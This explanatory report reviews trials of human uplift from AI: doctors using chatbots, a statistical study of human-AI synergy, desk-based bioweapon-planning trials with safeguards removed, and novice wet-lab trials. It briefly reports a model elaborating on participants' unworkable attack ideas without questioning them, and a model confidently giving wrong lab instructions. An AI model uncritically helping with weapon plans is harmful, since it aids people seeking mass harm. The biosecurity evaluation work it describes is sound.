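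One way to compare these trials is to ask how much of the AI's lead the doctors captured:

share captured = (score with AI − score without AI) ÷ (AI-alone score − score without AI)

| | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
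| Trained doctors in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | 82.9% | 71% |
| Chanda and colleagues, AI with citations | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

The shares are rough because the trials used different cases and graders, and the 2024 figures are medians. They suggest that the very low share in 2024 is not typical of doctors using AI. Doctors with AI did not outscore the AI alone in any of these trials. The novices in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues also often did worse than the AI alone. Epocrates, a medical reference service, cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which pairing people with AI lowered performance when the AI was better than the people.

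Doctors using an AI could do better than the AI alone. In the dermatology study, they would have scored 94%, compared with the AI's 87.5%, if they had kept all their own correct answers and adopted the AI's answer whenever only the AI was right.

### Is working with AI a separate skill?

People may get more out of AI because they are good at the task or because they are good at working with AI. To separate the two, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed 11,008 answers that 667 people gave to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first answered three questions alone, then nine more with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, assigned at random.

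Their statistical model is a form of item response theory, a method for separating the ability of test-takers from the difficulty of the questions. For person i and question j:

log-odds of a correct answer alone = θᵢ − βⱼ

log-odds of a correct answer with AI = κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ)

Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of a correct answer, and log-odds of 1 mean a 73% chance. θ is the person's ability without AI, and κ is their ability with it. β is how hard the question is without AI, and γ is how much that difficulty changes with AI. If working with AI took no skill of its own, a simpler model with one ability per person would predict the answers just as well, but it did clearly worse.

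Skill at working with AI overlaps with solo ability, but the size of the overlap is uncertain. The main estimate of the correlation between them is 0.34, which means they share about 12% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Among people who answered six questions alone, which measures solo ability more precisely, the correlation was 0.64, or about 41% shared variation. There is good evidence that skill at working with AI is a second ability, but it may be less independent of solo ability than the main estimate implies.

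An advantage in solo ability made less than half as much difference with AI as without it, so the gap between strong and weak participants narrowed. The multiple-choice format explains some of this, because people who already scored highly had little room to improve. Skill with AI helped more on questions that the model was good at. Riedl and Weidmann argue that AI can therefore reduce inequality in one skill while increasing the rewards for another, which may be why some workplace studies found that it narrowed gaps and others that it widened them.

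The choice of model also mattered less when a person was using it. GPT-4o alone answered 71% of the questions correctly and Llama 39%, but the scores of people using them were only about six points apart. On average, people gained from both models, unlike the participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues. This is likely because each multiple-choice question already contained the necessary information, so users did not have to work out what to tell the chatbot.

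Riedl and Weidmann also studied what makes someone good at working with AI. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person knows and intends, strongly predicts how well people work in human teams. The researchers had AI models rate each user's messages for signs of it, such as tailoring a request to the information the chatbot had. People with higher ratings did better with AI but had no clear advantage when working alone.

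Experience with chatbots could explain this, but not why the AI also gave better replies on questions where a user's rating was above that user's own average, since experience does not change from one question to the next. However, the rating and the reply both depend on the same prompt, and a clear, detailed prompt would improve both, whether or not the user had thought about what the chatbot knew. The overall link is also weak. Theory of mind has a correlation of 0.22 with the part of AI skill unrelated to solo ability, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation.

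Each person used only one model and answered questions from only one subject, so the data cannot show whether someone who works well with GPT-4o on physics would also do well with another model or kind of task. Some of the relevant behaviour is also hard to measure. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) scores users' habits from their chats. Its human raters agreed fairly well on how often people asked for concepts to be clarified, but hardly at all on how specifically they described the context of their task. Many of the chatbot users in the medical scenarios did worse because they left out context.

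It is still unclear how much practice or teaching improves this skill. The doctors in the 2025 trial had more experience with AI than those in the 2024 trial, but they also had different software. In the consulting trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, prompting advice helped only on the tasks that GPT-4 handled well.

### Models that ask the questions

One reply to the trial with the public is that newer models can ask for missing information, so users need less skill. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask people with questions about their own health for details they might not think to mention. In interviews, people valued being asked, even when it delayed the answer by several turns. In a randomised comparison, 130 people rated the tuned version more helpful than the ordinary one and its questions more relevant,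 but these ratings do not show whether its answers were more accurate.

*SymptomAI* (2026) offers better evidence on accuracy. It randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five AI agents in the Fitbit health app. Agents that interviewed people about their symptoms before offering a diagnosis were substantially more accurate than ones that let the user lead the conversation. Accuracy was measured as agreement with a clinician's diagnosis reported by the user, which only 1,228 people provided. The result suggests that a good interview can recover much of what users would leave out. It does not show that users then pick the right answer from the AI's suggestions, which users also struggled to do in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

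Models could also get better at interviewing patients. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models scored between 58% and 69% when they had limited patient information and between 86% and 91% when they had all of it. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested whether fifteen models could obtain such information by questioning a simulated patient. They were much less accurate than when they read the full record, and their accuracy stopped improving after about 6 to 12 turns. They often ended the interview early or missed findings that would have distinguished one condition from another. When resident doctors asked the questions, accuracy was nearly twice as high, in fewer turns. The exact figures may not apply to real patients, since simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the earlier trial.

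Chatbots can give bad advice even when they have complete information. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on questions such as how urgently to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on written cases. The chatbot recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for care at home, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of advice. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues in response that the test's design contributed to the failures.

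Better models could also make the user's skill more important. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains in models' medical knowledge would help real users or only widen the gap between how well users do with the AI and how well the AI does alone. Riedl and Weidmann found that skill with AI helps most where the model is accurate, which suggests that the gap between users would widen as models improve. But both models in their data date from 2024, and an AI that interviewed users well and explained its answer clearly might do much of what skilled users now do for themselves.

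## Biology questions on a computer: from no clear effect to a fourfold gain

No one can safely test whether AI would help someone make a biological weapon, so researchers run desk-based trials in which participants write plans or answer questions about related biology. Their work is scored by outside specialists or against an answer key. The first controlled trials of this kind, published in 2024, found no statistically significant effect. Most later trials have found gains, the largest about fourfold, but one from July 2026 again found no confirmed effect in biology.

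### The first trials, with models from 2023 and 2024

RAND, an American research organisation, had 15 small teams role-play planning a biological attack, and randomly gave each team either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the viability of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If AI had made no difference, a gap at least as large would still have appeared 64% of the time.

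With so few teams, RAND could easily have missed a real effect. If half the teams had a model, the exercise had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.5 standard deviations or more, which is very large. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and the teams used public versions, which sometimes refused to help.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, divided 30 participants among three groups in an early trial and found no significant effect either. OpenAI's trial was larger, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. These gains were not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that AI helps experts more than students. OpenAI supplied research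 versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards, which made refusals less of a problem than in RAND's exercise.

### Anthropic's planning trial in 2025

Few developers repeated such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. It omits OpenAI's trial from the year before.

Anthropic described that trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports how it tested the two models before releasing them in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

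| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one. Every participant, including those with Opus 4, made at least one critical error, so a higher score meant a more complete plan but not a workable one.

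Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would significantly increase it. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out the need for stronger protections. This was reasonable because the groups were small. If ±13% is the standard deviation among nine people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. A ratio of 5 was also impossible, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4.

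Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, and judged that Sonnet 4 did not need them. The trial was only part of the evidence. Biosecurity specialists who questioned Opus 4 over three days saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, and the model did much better than its predecessor on automated virology tasks. *Activating ASL3 Protections* says Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 required the new protections. Anthropic later called the decision precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have a basic scientific education.

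Anthropic also warned that written plans are a much weaker test than a real attempt, which would require materials, persistence and practical skill.

### The fourfold gain

The study by Zhang and colleagues was a joint project of Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. It used eight sets of biology tasks instead of the single planning exercise. The tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions with a limit of 90 minutes each to a virology design exercise of up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could consult several models and compare their answers. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it was released, Claude Opus 4.

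Ten of the 57 participants, most with backgrounds in the humanities or social sciences, worked through 206 questions from six of the sets over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so this part of the study was not randomised. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, usually on a single long coding task.

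The 95% interval for the odds ratio, reported with the 4.16 figure, runs from 2.63 to 6.87. At a baseline accuracy of 5%, this corresponds to a risk ratio between about 2.4 and 5.3, so the gain is large even at the lower end.

### Differences between task sets

AI users scored higher on seven of the eight sets. The table shows three tasks with large gains and the one set where AI users did no better.

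| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| Questions on working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 |
| Best result on a coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 |
| Long virology design exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 |

Of the first three, the virology questions have the largest ratio but the smallest gain in points, because hardly anyone could answer them without AI. On another coding task, nobody in either group scored above zero.

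Unlike the other exercises, the long exercise gave everyone the published paper it was based on. Zhang and colleagues think this removed most of AI's advantage, since participants no longer had to find the right source, only understand it. The instructions also left out a section by mistake, and the researchers marked that part on the remaining criteria. The exercise therefore suggests that much of the gain on the other exercises came from finding information, but it doesn't establish that AI is useless once people have the right paper.

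### Differences between users

Only ten people answered most of the questions, so the study provides little evidence about how uplift varied between individuals. The participants were novices in biology, but some already had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, and the group included professional red-teamers, who test AI systems by trying to misuse them. People with less experience with AI might have gained less.

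Most AI users said in their notes that they had checked the models' output, and about half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which is unsurprising on questions where the models were more accurate than the users. Deferring would hurt on tasks where the models were wrong.

AI users were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without AI. A novice who relied on such answers in a long procedure would soon run into an error and not know which step had caused it.

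### The comparison with experts

Four of the sets had scores from experts who could use the internet but not AI. Novices with AI outscored these experts on three of the four. The novices scored 27.7% on the virology questions, compared with the experts' 22.2%, and 41.3% on the human pathogen questions, compared with 31.0%. The experts scored higher on molecular biology, with 32.5% compared with the novices' 25.3%.

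The comparison favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each question, while experts had only 15 to 30. Only the novices had AI, so the comparison also cannot show whether experts would keep their advantage if both groups used it.

### Where the AI did better alone

On the molecular biology questions, AI alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices using it. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research questions, AI alone scored 60.5% and novices using it scored 42.2%. As with the medical chatbots, people often failed to get the model's best answer or to recognise it.

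The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended questions. However, some of these questions were posted in full online and a few participants came across them, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on this set early. The set ended up with only 18 questions, so a handful of leaked answers could account for the novices' lead.

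Models working alone now score much higher. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored all of its human experts on its question sets. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% on the virology questions, about twice what novices had scored with the models of 2025. Novices who copied a current model's answers would probably gain much more than fourfold on these questions.

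### Trials in the 2026 system cards

Because the strongest models now beat experts on question sets, Anthropic has moved to harder tasks and better-trained participants. To test Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point scheme and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

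| Group | People or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six people with only the internet, earning 64% of the available points compared with 37%, a ratio of 1.7. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures per protocol notable.

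People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model was not necessarily less helpful, because the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the others had three. The result does show how much factors other than the model can affect such measurements.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a scenario involving a catastrophic biological agent. Graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without questioning them. Like the Kenyan business adviser, a chatbot that does this most helps people who can already tell good ideas from bad.

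### Specialists and generalists with the same AI

The card for Mythos 5 compares pairs of people who all had the model, on the harmless task of protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs produced better and more feasible strategies than every specialist pair.

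Anthropic says this suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but there were only six pairs. If the ranking were random, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. There was also no group without AI, so the exercise does not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without the model.

Graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. The pairs took 16 hours. Assuming eight-hour days, this implies that they finished more than thirty times faster. If one person would have done the work without AI, the pairs used about one-eighteenth as many person-hours. The estimate may be unreliable, because the graders were judging finished documents, and experienced programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged how much time AI saved even on their own work.

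Five three-person teams without specialist expertise also used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic scenario. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but critical gaps remained in every plan.

Not every model release includes a human trial. The biology results in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, all come from automated tests. For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the second conclusion was probably right, but objected that Anthropic's judgement may have rested on fewer than ten experts and that no outside group had checked it.

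### Amazon's trial

The trial by Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. One group wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second, another had AI from the start, and a third had only a search engine. This let the researchers measure separately how much AI helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

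Specialists who did not know which group had written a plan rated its accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The trial confirmed "material uplift" only for radiological weapons, although specialists sometimes rated AI-assisted instructions in other fields as highly as an expert's. A gain counted as material only if it was both statistically significant and large enough to matter, so there may still have been a smaller gain in biology. The result applies only to the model Amazon tested, and stronger models may help more.

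### What could produce such different figures

The main desk-based trials differ in almost every respect that could affect uplift.

| AI tested | Participants | Safeguards | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from summer 2023 (RAND) | Teams of mixed backgrounds | On | No significant effect |
| GPT-4 | Students and PhD biologists | Reduced | Gains under one point in ten, not significant |
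| Claude Opus 4 | People recruited through contractors | Removed | 2.5 times the score |
| Several models from 2025 | Novices | On | 4.16 times, with an odds-ratio interval |
| Claude Mythos Preview | PhD biologists | Removed | 1.7 times the score |
| Amazon's model | People with some biology education | Pre-release test | No confirmed material uplift |

**Model generation** clearly matters, and the best evidence comes from comparisons that use the same task and marking scheme. On Anthropic's planning task, the ratio was 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the updated marking scheme, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. But model generation is not the only factor, since the trial with Mythos Preview produced a smaller ratio than the trial with Opus 4, which was released about a year earlier.

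A likely reason is the strength of the control group, since PhD biologists can do a fair amount of the work themselves. If the control group in the Opus 4 trial had scored 37%, as the biologists did in the later one, the same 63% with AI would have given a ratio of 1.7 instead of 2.53. The tasks and marking schemes differed, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the ratio can fall even when the model improves. The long virology exercise also fits this explanation, because giving everyone the key paper strengthened the control group and the uplift disappeared.

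Low motivation could also have hurt the control group's performance in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Most people who answered the written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, and they could stop once they had made no real progress for half an hour. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave participants little reason to cheat. It also gave those without AI little reason to persist with a hard question.

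**The time allowed** can raise or lower the measured uplift. In that study, AI users' scores rose during the session on most task sets, while scores without AI barely changed, so the uplift would have been smaller in a shorter session. On a task that people can eventually solve with a search engine, extra time would let the control group catch up.

**Refusals** reduce measured uplift when the model keeps its safeguards. Two of the four models that Zhang and colleagues ran alone on the long virology exercise refused most or all of its prompts, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. The human participants seem to have had less trouble, since 89.6% of AI users reportedly gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. But an AI model produced that figure by reading their written notes, so anyone who met a refusal and did not mention it counts as having had no difficulty. The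 percentages in this part of the paper also fit a total of 77, but the study had only 57 people, which suggests that some were counted more than once.

Current safeguards may make more difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in biological and chemical risk and describes corresponding safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the largest model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. A trial with safeguards removed estimates how much the model could help someone who stole it or got around its safeguards, while a trial with them on estimates how much help an ordinary user would get.

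The scoring rule may explain much of the difference between a modest gain and a fourfold one. Many of the questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues list between four and ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if the participant identifies every true statement and no false ones. If a question has five statements and a participant judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵. Someone who is right on 55% of single statements therefore gets 5% of the questions right, and someone who is right on 77% gets 27%. These percentages are close to the actual scores on the virology questions. The second person is only 1.4 times as accurate on single statements but gets more than five times as many questions right.

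AI users also did better when the researchers gave partial credit, so the gain does not depend on strict marking. Strict marking makes the ratio larger, but it is arguably appropriate for work in which one wrong step ruins the rest.

In the planning trials, strict marking would have the opposite effect and hide the uplift. The biologists with Mythos Preview earned 1.7 times as many points as those with the internet alone, but no one in either group wrote a complete protocol. If the trial had scored only whether the protocol would work, both groups would have received zero.

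## Novices in a real laboratory

Three published trials have tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, rather than plan it or answer questions about it. None found a statistically significant effect on whether people finished. Hong and colleagues ran by far the largest of the three, at the research nonprofit Active Site, and found signs that AI modestly improved people's progress toward finishing.

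### Skill that is hard to write down

Some specialists doubt that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives as examples the visual cues a biologist uses to judge how a reaction is going and the steps that everyone in a laboratory knows but nobody has written into the protocol. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera adds muscle memory and sense memory, and argues that people learn them from a mentor at the bench.

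Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley collected oral histories from past state weapons programmes and concluded that access to technology was not the main barrier to making bioweapons (*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Hear This Idea podcast). In her view, people wrongly assume the weapons are easy to make because the equipment has ordinary uses and anyone can buy it.

Tacit knowledge can become less of a barrier, though. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology had already eroded parts of it. For example, a video can show a hand movement that a written protocol leaves out. The trials test whether a chatbot can do something similar.

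### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many already knew some biology.

All participants first took a four-hour course in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. From late June to late August 2025, participants worked by themselves in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

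Participants had five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, because someone building a virus from its genetic sequence would need similar skills. For each task, participants received a goal but no protocol, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

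AI developers helped pay for the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Hong and colleagues say funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

The trial gave participants a working laboratory and tested each task separately, so passing all five would not show that someone could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project.

### Results by task

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
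|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

AI users did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, so AI may have made no difference on any task.

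The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, where the gap between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average, counting the full study period for people who never succeeded, and they typically needed three attempts instead of four. But the study had several tasks and measures, so one could easily come close to significance by chance.

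Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. This comparison is less reliable because people knew which group they were in when they decided whether to keep coming. Sixty-four people stayed in each group, but the kinds of people who stayed may have differed between the groups.

### Why nine completions settle little

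Only nine people completed all three tasks in the core sequence, four in the AI group and five in the internet group. The AI group still did better on two of the three tasks. Twelve AI users succeeded at cloning and 14 at virus production, but few did both. In the internet group, 14 succeeded at cloning and nine at virus production. The main result therefore depended on how often the same people happened to succeed at all three tasks.

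Hong and colleagues chose their sample size on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, many more than did. They had expected more than half of the internet group to manage cloning, for instance, but only 18% did. With the completion rate they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%, more than a quarter of the time.

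To get more out of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one model. Across 153 people this gives 765 results, 279 of them successes, instead of nine completions. In simplified form, for person i and task j:

log-odds of success = aⱼ + uᵢ + bⱼ × AI

Here a is how easy the task is, u is the person's general skill, and b is the effect of AI on that task. AI is 1 for people who had it and 0 for the rest. The model includes u because five results from one person are not independent evidence. It also assumes that the effects of AI on the five tasks are related. It therefore pulls each estimate towards the average, especially where there are few successes, so the estimate for a task such as RNA measurement also uses results from the other tasks. This makes the estimates more precise, but the answer then depends on AI helping by a similar amount on each task.

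In the model, the estimated success rate on a typical task of this kind is about 1.4 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For completing the core sequence, the estimated ratio is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

Pooling raised the bottom of the interval for the core sequence from 0.24 to 0.69 but barely lowered the top, from 2.62 to 2.35. The pooled interval gives good reason to think that AI did not badly hinder these novices, but it could still have doubled their success rate. The top of the interval matters most for an evaluation of dangerous capabilities. A fourfold gain, like the one on computer-based questions, looks unlikely for this laboratory work with mid-2025 models.

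The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Other versions of the model gave similar overall estimates. In a simple count, AI users passed 39% of all their tasks and the internet group passed 34%, a smaller ratio of 1.15. But that count weights the liquid-measuring task the same as the others, and 78% succeeded on that task without AI, so its ratio could not exceed 1.29.

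### Further along, but not finished

To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The share who did was larger in the AI group for every step except the final step of cloning.

This is less decisive than it sounds. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to lead at every later step. The researchers allowed for this by modelling the furthest step each person reached. They estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

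Some of the AI users' lead came from starting sooner. In the cloning task, they submitted their first request for materials earlier than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. With more time, some of the AI users who were ahead might have finished, or they might have got stuck at the same difficult steps as everyone else.

### Did some novices gain more than others?

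Hong and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of AI depended on a person's nonverbal reasoning, experience of biology or previous use of AI, and detected no difference for any of the three. They could run these tests only on cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

The table shows how the odds ratio for AI changes with each standard deviation increase in the trait. A value of 1 means the trait makes no difference, and a value below 1 means people with more of the trait gained less from AI.

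| Trait | Change in AI's odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | × 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 |
| Biology experience | × 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 |
| Previous use of AI | × 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 |

These intervals are too wide to rule out large differences. People with better reasoning scores might have gained twice as much from AI, or half as much. The estimate for previous AI use suggests that experienced users don't gain the most, but it could easily be due to chance, and participants rated their own experience.

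Reasoning did predict success itself. Each additional standard deviation nearly doubled the odds of succeeding at cell culture, both without AI (a factor of 1.95) and with it (1.84). There was no sign that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker participants on this task, unlike on the multiple-choice questions that Riedl and Weidmann studied.

Among participants with access to AI, those who used it more did not do detectably better. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and success. The evidence is weak because participants chose how much to use the AI. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, which could hide a benefit from using the AI.

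### How the novices used the models

AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. The records show no image uploads for 40% of these users, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. The true share without uploads may be lower, since the records covered ChatGPT and Gemini but not Claude.

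Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the idea that people learn techniques such as sterile handling better by watching than by reading. AI may still have helped, because an AI user could get most of their advice from chatbots but value one good video more.

Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users also became less convinced that AI was helping them, while participants without it became more convinced that it would have helped. METR's programmers, by contrast, still thought after their trial that AI had saved them time, perhaps because a slowdown in programming is harder to notice than a dead cell culture.

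The transcripts suggest that the models were better at helping with cell culture than with cloning. People obtained usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning, which involved analysing DNA sequences, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents.

### What two smaller studies observed

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four in the o1 group and three in the internet-only group had succeeded.

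If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour would still occur about one time in four. Experts helped people in both groups when they got stuck, sometimes with the wording of a prompt, so the success rates do not show what novices would have managed alone.

Watching the participants was more informative. While preparing the study, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound. Volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. The model also repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, points out that such confident errors can waste hours at the bench and may lead people to improvise unsafely. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

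The Los Alamos team also argues against significance tests in studies like this, because participants vary too much. But that variation is a reason to recruit more participants. Although close observation did reveal problems that would not show up in a success rate, a developer cannot use observation alone to measure how much a model raises the chance of success.

Anthropic ran an even smaller pilot in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures. It found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. The procedures may equally have been too easy to reveal either that obstacle or a benefit from AI.

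### Lack of hands-on skill, or bad advice?

The simplest explanation for the Active Site result is that the novices lacked skills that a chatbot could not teach them. Most people in both groups failed at cloning and virus production despite having weeks to practise. Working scientists may face a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but it helps less in the laboratory.

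Cell culture doesn't fit this explanation well. It requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it, and it is the task with the best evidence that AI helped. AI users did no better than the internet group at cloning, even though part of that task was done entirely on a computer.

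Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), a team from SecureBio and RAND, looked at that part more closely in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reread the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks. Before starting the bench work, participants had to work out which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so most appeared to have failed at the bench work.

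But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and some then used the wrong ones. The team found that only 29 had chosen both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

The 41% may overstate how well a typical novice would do, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. These figures also cover only the AI group, so we can't tell from them whether AI made people more or less likely to choose correctly. Many participants chose incorrectly and would have failed however well they worked at the bench, and the transcripts suggest that wrong advice from the models was partly to blame.

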